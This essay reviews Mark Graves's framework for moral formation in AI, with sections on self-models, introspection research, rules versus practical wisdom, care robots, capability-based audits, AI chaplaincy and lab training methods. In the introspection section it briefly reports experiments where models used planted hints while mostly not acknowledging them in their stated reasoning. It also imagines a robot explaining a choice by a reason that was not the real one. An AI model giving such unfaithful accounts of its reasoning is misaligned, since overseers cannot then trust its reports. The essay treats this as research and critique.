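Even if "body" is a fair word for hardware and software, the human levels may be a poor guide to AI. The theologian Marius Dorobantu expects any virtues of a strong AI to be very unlike ours. According to ISCAST's *Why AI's Virtues Will Be Different from Ours*, a summary of his paper, such a system would differ radically from people in its embodiment, its needs and the world it perceives. Fraser Watts (2024) notes that computers often reach human-level performance by methods that are not humanlike, as in chess, and suggests that they might approach virtue differently too.

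Graves concedes part of this. He deliberately made the stages human-centred because the AI would have to act in a human-centred world, and he says that a more accurate self-model might distinguish hardware, software and computation. Having to act in a human-centred world is a good reason for an AI to model people at five levels, but a weaker reason for it to model itself that way. A language model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, and the first stage does not specify whether "its own extent" means one conversation, one data centre or all the copies together.

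The comparison with McAdams is loose as well. In 2022 Graves likened stable traits to symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, and an agent's more changeable goals and beliefs to machine learning. A year later, he instead matched machine learning with an actor's habitual responses and symbolic AI with the cognitive structures. Either pairing is defensible, which suggests that the psychology does not yet constrain the engineering much.

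The most serious gap is that Graves does not specify an algorithm for any of the stages, a training signal that would reward progress through them, or a test that would show when a system had reached one. Any current chatbot can write a paragraph about the dignity of a woman who needs her dinner, and the design gives no way to tell whether a robot that writes one is a moral actor or has only learned how people write about morality.

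Graves presents the design as an initial framework and explains why no such system exists yet. He says AI researchers could build a system for moral reasoning but would not know what it needed to learn. Philosophers and theologians might have the knowledge to assemble the training data, but they cannot tell what is required until a system exists. He calls these needs "deadlocked" and offers the levels and stages as a shared outline that would let both groups start. This is reasonable for a first proposal, but no experiment has tested it yet.

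### What later systems changed

Some of the obstacles Graves described no longer exist. In 2021 he called the third computer level speculative because no AI matched the intelligence of an animal. In 2022 he warned that speaking of "an AI" assumed a cohesion that the separate branches of research had not achieved. By late 2026, a single system can take in text and images, hold a conversation, and operate software or a robot. Graves has kept up with the change. He told ReligionWise about religion conferences where speakers said AI would never do something and a practitioner in the room replied that it already was.

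Language models also developed in an order that Graves did not expect. He thought that builders would need psychological models, resting on biological ones, to connect the physical world with language. Language models learned from text instead, and could discuss Kant before anyone used them to control a robot arm. They also did not need the symbolic methods that Graves thought would suit the moral-spiritual level. The levels may still depend on one another logically, since a system cannot represent a gift to the hungry without some representation of hunger, but it can get that representation from people's descriptions. The five levels now look more useful as a checklist of what an AI should represent than as a sequence for building one.

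Graves doubted that machine learning could combine complex models with "online" learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, and this caution has held up better. Deployed language models can save notes about a task and consult them later, but they usually keep the same parameters until their developer trains them again. A note that "she cannot reach the floor" will help with the next delivery, but it is less clear that a collection of notes amounts to a habit in Gelpi's sense.

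### Do models represent themselves?

Self-reckoning was hypothetical in 2022, but researchers have since tested whether language models have information about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. In the survey's most favourable example, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on the same behaviour, which suggests it was using information an outside observer lacked. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

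*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asked what it noticed. Models could sometimes detect and name the concept. Some could also distinguish their own output from words the experimenters had inserted as if the model had written them. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both since superseded, generally did best, but the ability was highly unreliable.

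Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation for some of these successes. They re-examined a task in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers with access only to the input did just as well. They also found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the input. The models may therefore be detecting that something is odd without recognizing that the oddity is in their internal states.

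Much of this research sets a higher standard than Graves does, because he explicitly leaves out awareness of inner processing. His causal actor needs to identify which events it caused and predict what it will do next. The tests on inserted words and on hypothetical behaviour come closest to measuring these abilities and give his idea some support.

A separate problem is whether a model's account of itself is accurate. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, treats some self-knowledge as established and examines whether training distorts what models say about themselves. Distortion also occurs in ordinary tasks. The survey describes experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a question, but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people also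 confidently give reasons that were not the real causes of their choices. A robot built to Graves's design could therefore pass over the hungry man because its software rewards punctuality, explain that it was keeping a promise, and then judge itself by that explanation.

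## How could moral formation guide the building of AI?

Graves applies the idea of moral formation to AI systems, the people who build them and the people who use them. His advice is most usable for the builders, perhaps because psychologists and theologians already know something about forming humans. It is less clear what could shape software's character the way older colleagues, customs and years of repetition shape an apprentice mechanic's.

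### Why rules are not enough

Graves thinks moral rules are easier to learn than to follow. He notes in *Theological Foundations* that children of about eight to ten can already reason morally. Adults know what they learned in kindergarten, but struggle to act on it when their desires conflict and they cannot foresee the consequences.

Rules can also conflict with each other. The machine ethicist Susan Anderson argues that neither a theory with a single absolute duty nor Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics is adequate for AI. She would start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Someone still has to decide which duty is weightier, and Anderson suggests working first on AI that advises people about such decisions. Graves agrees that this is a reasonable start, but thinks that pre-programmed solutions will fail in varied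 situations. A system with practical wisdom would have to learn in order to form its own dispositions.

Graves divides the work into four tasks. Suppose a care robot is helping a man who has just come home from a hip operation and wants to walk to the bench in his garden. The exercise would help him recover, but he might fall, so the duty to do good conflicts with the duty to avoid harm.

The first task is to acquire general knowledge of the good. The robot needs to know both duties and other ways of seeing the case, such as an ethic of care, which would take into account what the garden means to him. Graves points out that this knowledge is spread over hundreds or thousands of texts, few of which the educated public knows. Language models have since absorbed much of it.

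The second is recognising the conflict and the robot's own part in it. Software that treats the request as route planning will miss the conflict. The robot also has to represent that the man will lean on its arm, that he might not attempt the walk without it, and that refusing him has consequences too.

The third task links general goods to what Graves calls proximate goods, the ones within reach. The robot can pursue "recovery" or "safety" only through specific choices, such as taking a dry path, suggesting a rest halfway, or waiting until his daughter is home. These choices may remove much of the conflict. Graves says that builders lack an account of proximate goods precise enough for them to work out what a system must perceive. For example, if the robot's sensors cannot detect wet leaves, it cannot choose to avoid them, however good its ethical theory is.

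The fourth task is learning from the results of each walk to improve the next decision. This may be the hardest, because the results are sparse and ambiguous. If the risk were one fall in fifty walks, the robot would still have about a 45 percent chance of completing forty walks without one, and it could learn to be careless from that clean record. The man might also come back unhurt but frightened, and the robot would need some way to take that into account.

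Graves suggests that moral reasoning might be no harder to develop than human-level vision or language. A current language model can discuss the garden example sensibly, which supports him on reasoning but also suggests that reasoning was never the main obstacle. Groff and Symons (2023) object more fundamentally that Aristotle's notion of full moral virtue is hard to capture in any straightforward algorithm. Their objection seems strongest against attempts to write down a procedure for ranking duties. It is less clear how far it applies to systems that learn their dispositions from examples.

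### Giving a system a purpose

A robot that resolves conflicts well still needs a goal. Graves takes as his example Frimer and Walker's moral exemplars, whose personal ambitions serve communal ends. An exercise app shows why it matters which goal serves the other. If its developer rewards it for daily use, it counts as a failure when a patient recovers and deletes it. The same deletion would count as a success if the developer valued daily use only as a means to her recovery.

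Frimer and Walker's research supports this only by analogy, because they studied people with ambitions of their own. Graves's moral actor has no motives, so its designers would have to supply both the ambition and the purpose it serves.

Graves looks for that end in *Apprehending AI moral purpose in practical wisdom* (2024), whose abstract is on PhilPeople. He divides practical wisdom into three processes. The proximate process concerns the situation and includes perceiving what it offers for moral purposes, as when the robot recognizes that the man could lean on its arm. The mediating process concerns the individual system, whose learned patterns and commitments affect how it interprets the situation. The distal process concerns the community around the system. Drawing again on Josiah Royce, Graves imagines people and technology continually combining different interpretations of the good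 and adjusting the AI to match.

On this account, an AI's purpose comes from the human struggle to work out what ought to be. Its builders therefore don't have to commit early to one ethical theory, which might work badly in unforeseen circumstances. But somebody still has to decide who belongs to the community and what the robot should do while its members disagree. If nurses think the man should walk to the bench and his family thinks he should stay in his chair, "a diverse interpretation of the good" does not determine what the robot should do.

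### Training the builders' attention

Graves and the philosopher Emanuele Ratti have worked on a more immediate problem. A data scientist who builds a medical system makes hundreds of small technical decisions, any of which might affect thousands or millions of patients. The principle "do no harm" is little help when she has to decide, for example, how to fill in a missing value in a table.

*Cultivating Moral Attention*, a 2021 paper that Graves co-wrote, treats ethics as a skill that data scientists exercise as they work, whereas much of the field treats it as compliance with principles. In an essay for the University of San Francisco, Graves takes his ideal of moral attention from the philosopher and mystic Simone Weil, for whom loving a neighbour meant being able to ask, "What are you going through?" He admits that many people find such attention hard during complex technical work, and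 thinks it takes practice.

Considering why a cell in a dataset is empty is a good exercise. Three patients with diabetes might lack a blood sugar result because one had no transport to the clinic, another ignored medical advice, and the third tests carefully at home but never reports the numbers. Filling all three gaps with the average hides these differences.

Howard Curzer and Anne Epstein objected in 2022 that this kind of ethics could go wrong. They distinguished protecting the disadvantaged from protecting the data, and argued that pursuing the first at the expense of good scientific practice can harm everyone, including the disadvantaged. The reply, *Who Is a Good Data Scientist?* (2022), uses the distinction to discuss how ethics and knowledge are related in science.

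In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) discuss a case that suggests the two aims are often hard to separate. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm used past spending on health care as a stand-in for medical risk, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But spending reflects illness only among people who can get care. Protecting the disadvantaged here meant measuring illness more accurately, so Curzer and Epstein should have welcomed the correction. Their worry still applies where helping one group would make the predictions worse for others.

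### Auditing for capabilities

Ratti and Graves use the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to specify what moral attention should focus on. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting can choose to eat.

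Whether a resource becomes an opportunity depends on personal, social and environmental conditions called conversion factors. A bicycle, for example, expands what a person can do far more in the Netherlands than in a desert. Ratti and Graves therefore want auditors to ask which conversion factors a patient needs to benefit from a system, and how its design accounts for them.

They prefer these questions to the common approaches of auditing an algorithm for principles or measuring its fairness. An auditor will struggle to find the part of an algorithm that contains a principle such as autonomy. Measuring fairness requires choosing between definitions that can exclude one another, and an off-the-shelf tool may hide that choice.

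Their medical example is an imagined company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select patients from health records. Adults decide what they eat, so the builders have to consider motivation as well as blood sugar. People without transport to a decent food shop are good candidates. But a homeless patient may have no freezer or microwave, which would make the meals useless to her.

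The data can cause less obvious problems. Builders prefer records that export cleanly and tend to drop scanned pages, because text recognition leaves gaps and mistakes. If the scanned pages come from poorer areas, dropping them excludes patients there from the programme before anyone has discussed who deserves a meal. When the builders later evaluate the system, they should count the cost of treating people it wrongly left out, and compare the meals with cheaper help such as nutritional advice.

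For the audit, the builders document what they did at each stage. An auditor draws up relevant terms and descriptions, and software finds the passages where they occur. Ethicists or social scientists then interpret the results. In *Mark Graves on Auditing Medical AI*, Graves says he was developing a search tool of this kind. Like his interview studies, the approach uses short texts to find moral content in long ones.

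A search can only find what somebody wrote down, though. Builders who assume that everyone owns a microwave are unlikely to mention microwaves, so the software would have nothing to flag. A good auditor could notice the omission, which is a reason to keep the human step. An AI system that learned from similar records might miss it too, which is a reason to be cautious about Graves's longer-term hope of having AI systems monitor the ethics of other AI systems. Ratti and Graves also simplify by auditing only for health, although Nussbaum holds that a society may not trade any of her ten central capabilities against another.

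### What use does to people

People form habits by using technology, too. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that when robots take over caring, humans lose the chance to become good at it. Graves and Compson accept the point and recommend AI that supports human carers over AI that replaces them. A robot that lifts a man with dementia out of bed might leave his daughter with more patience for talking to him, but if the robot also does the talking, she may get worse at talking with him herself.

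The effect on the person receiving care is harder to judge. Graves and Compson cite research in which some older patients in Japan preferred robots because they felt no obligation to return the favour. But the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that older people could choose robots, feel happier with them, and still be worse off because they lack respect and human company. Graves and Compson agree that purely robotic elder care would be dystopian, but they think some of it is inevitable and want it to be as compassionate as possible. That is a good reason for a hospital to improve the robots it already has, though not to buy more of them.

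Graves (2024), in *Modeling morality and spirituality in artificial chaplains*, considers chaplaincy, where the relationship is most of the service. A chaplain keeps people company through illness, doubt or grief, usually without trying to treat them. Wiseman (2024), in *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor*, calls such companionship a relational gold standard. He argues that generative AI is the wrong tool for it, but leaves open the possibility that some future technology might provide it.

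Evidence on this question is hard to collect. In *There's an App for That*, published by the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA), a chaplain describes joining a study of spiritual care for emergency trauma nurses troubled by moral injury, the distress people can feel after acting against their conscience or seeing others do so. The project leaders planned to use AI avatars instead of human chaplains, but suspended the study indefinitely after chaplains objected.

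Graves opened a chaplaincy forum, held by AI and Faith, at which the chaplain David Fleenor described the paradox that chatbots' replies frequently score higher for empathy than replies written by humans, yet the raters still prefer a human when they can have one. High ratings for a chatbot's replies are therefore weak evidence that patients would accept one as their chaplain, since part of what patients value may be that a person came to see them. People at the forum also discussed an expert study whose participants accepted AI for administrative work but divided sharply over its use with patients. They also worried that hospitals might use chatbots as an excuse to cut care.

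### Can the system itself be virtuous?

In *Gracing of Sociotechnical Virtues* (2025), his most theological answer, Graves looks for virtue in computational dispositions and norms, and considers AI together with the people who shape it and are shaped by it. A hospital's honesty about its mistakes, for example, might lie in software that reports its own errors, nurses who question the software, and managers who act on what they hear.

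In the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, practice can produce real virtues, but people need grace, or God's help, to reach their highest end. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Graves treats this need as compatible with a role for AI, even if virtue is never fully realised without grace.

The opposing view is that AI can only behave as if it were virtuous. Aristotle required a virtuous person to know what she is doing, to choose it for its own sake, and to act from a settled character. A trained model might have something like a settled character, but it is much harder to argue that it chooses an act for its own sake. Graves's moral actor would fail this condition because it is designed to have no motives. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whom Graves and Compson quote, summarises a common form of the objection: "simulated feeling is never feeling".

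Graves and Compson reply that cultures differ in their ideas of what a person is, and that Western AI research tends to assume an independent, calculating individual. Their reply shows that not everyone shares the objection's assumptions, but not that those assumptions are false. The sociotechnical argument is stronger because people can supply the motives that software lacks. A sceptic could accept this argument and still say that the hospital is honest because of its staff. The remaining disagreement is whether the software contributes any virtue of its own.

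### Other designs for virtuous machines

Like Graves's work, Nigel Crook and Joseph Corneli's VirtuosA (short for "virtuous algorithm") draws on both theology and science. Crook and Corneli adapt the Christian philosopher Dallas Willard's account of the person, relate it to structures in the brain, and describe how a robot might acquire behaviour akin to kindness. Unlike Graves, who starts from what an AI must represent about its world, they start from how the parts of a person work together to produce a habit.

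Fraser Watts turns to cognitive architectures, which specify the components of a mind and how they exchange information. This suits his concern that computers often match human performance by methods unlike ours. If two robots both offered the man an arm, only an account of their inner workings could show whether either did so through a process anything like a human's.

*EudAImonia* (Rusnak and Seals, 2024) emphasises that Aristotelian learners imitate an admirable person rather than only learning which principles to apply. It also distinguishes a single virtuous act from a character built by repetition. This creates a difficulty for machines that learn from exemplars' words or deeds, because a record of what a wise person did may leave out the alternatives she noticed and rejected.

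Jakob Stenseke went further than these by running virtue-based agents in a simulation. The agents had adjustable dispositions and learned from experience, with a reward meant to represent *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing. They faced a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which everyone gains by taking more of a shared resource until it runs out, and they learned to deal with this problem of cooperation. The simulation shows that engineers can build agents that do a small-scale version of Graves's fourth task. But Stenseke had to define flourishing for the agents, so the experiment could not test whether agents can work out what is good.

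### What the laboratories do

The companies that build large language models also have to choose between rules and judgement. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", though it also lists some things Claude should never do. It wants Claude to combine care and ethical motivation with practical wisdom. Graves also uses the term "practical wisdom", but the idea is old, so the shared term isn't evidence that Graves influenced the document.

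OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, first published in May 2024. In it, OpenAI tells models to follow what developers and users intend, within fixed limits that the company sets. Graves gives the central place to a community's interpretation of the good, which could conflict with what a particular user wants.

Both companies have good reason to keep some fixed limits. If training has given a model bad judgement, more freedom to act on that judgement makes matters worse. Outsiders can also check whether a model follows a simple prohibition more easily than they can check its disposition. Graves's argument that rules are insufficient is compatible with keeping them.

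The training methods somewhat resemble habituation. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers, and its preferences provide a reward for further training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches models the text of the company's safety policies and trains them to reason from it before answering.

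Such training gives a model a great deal of practice with correction, roughly as an apprenticeship does. But an apprentice mechanic also sees whether the repaired car comes back. A model can work through thousands of written cases about a man with a new hip walking on a garden path, but it learns only from judgements about the walk unless its developer finds out what happened to real patients and trains it on those outcomes.
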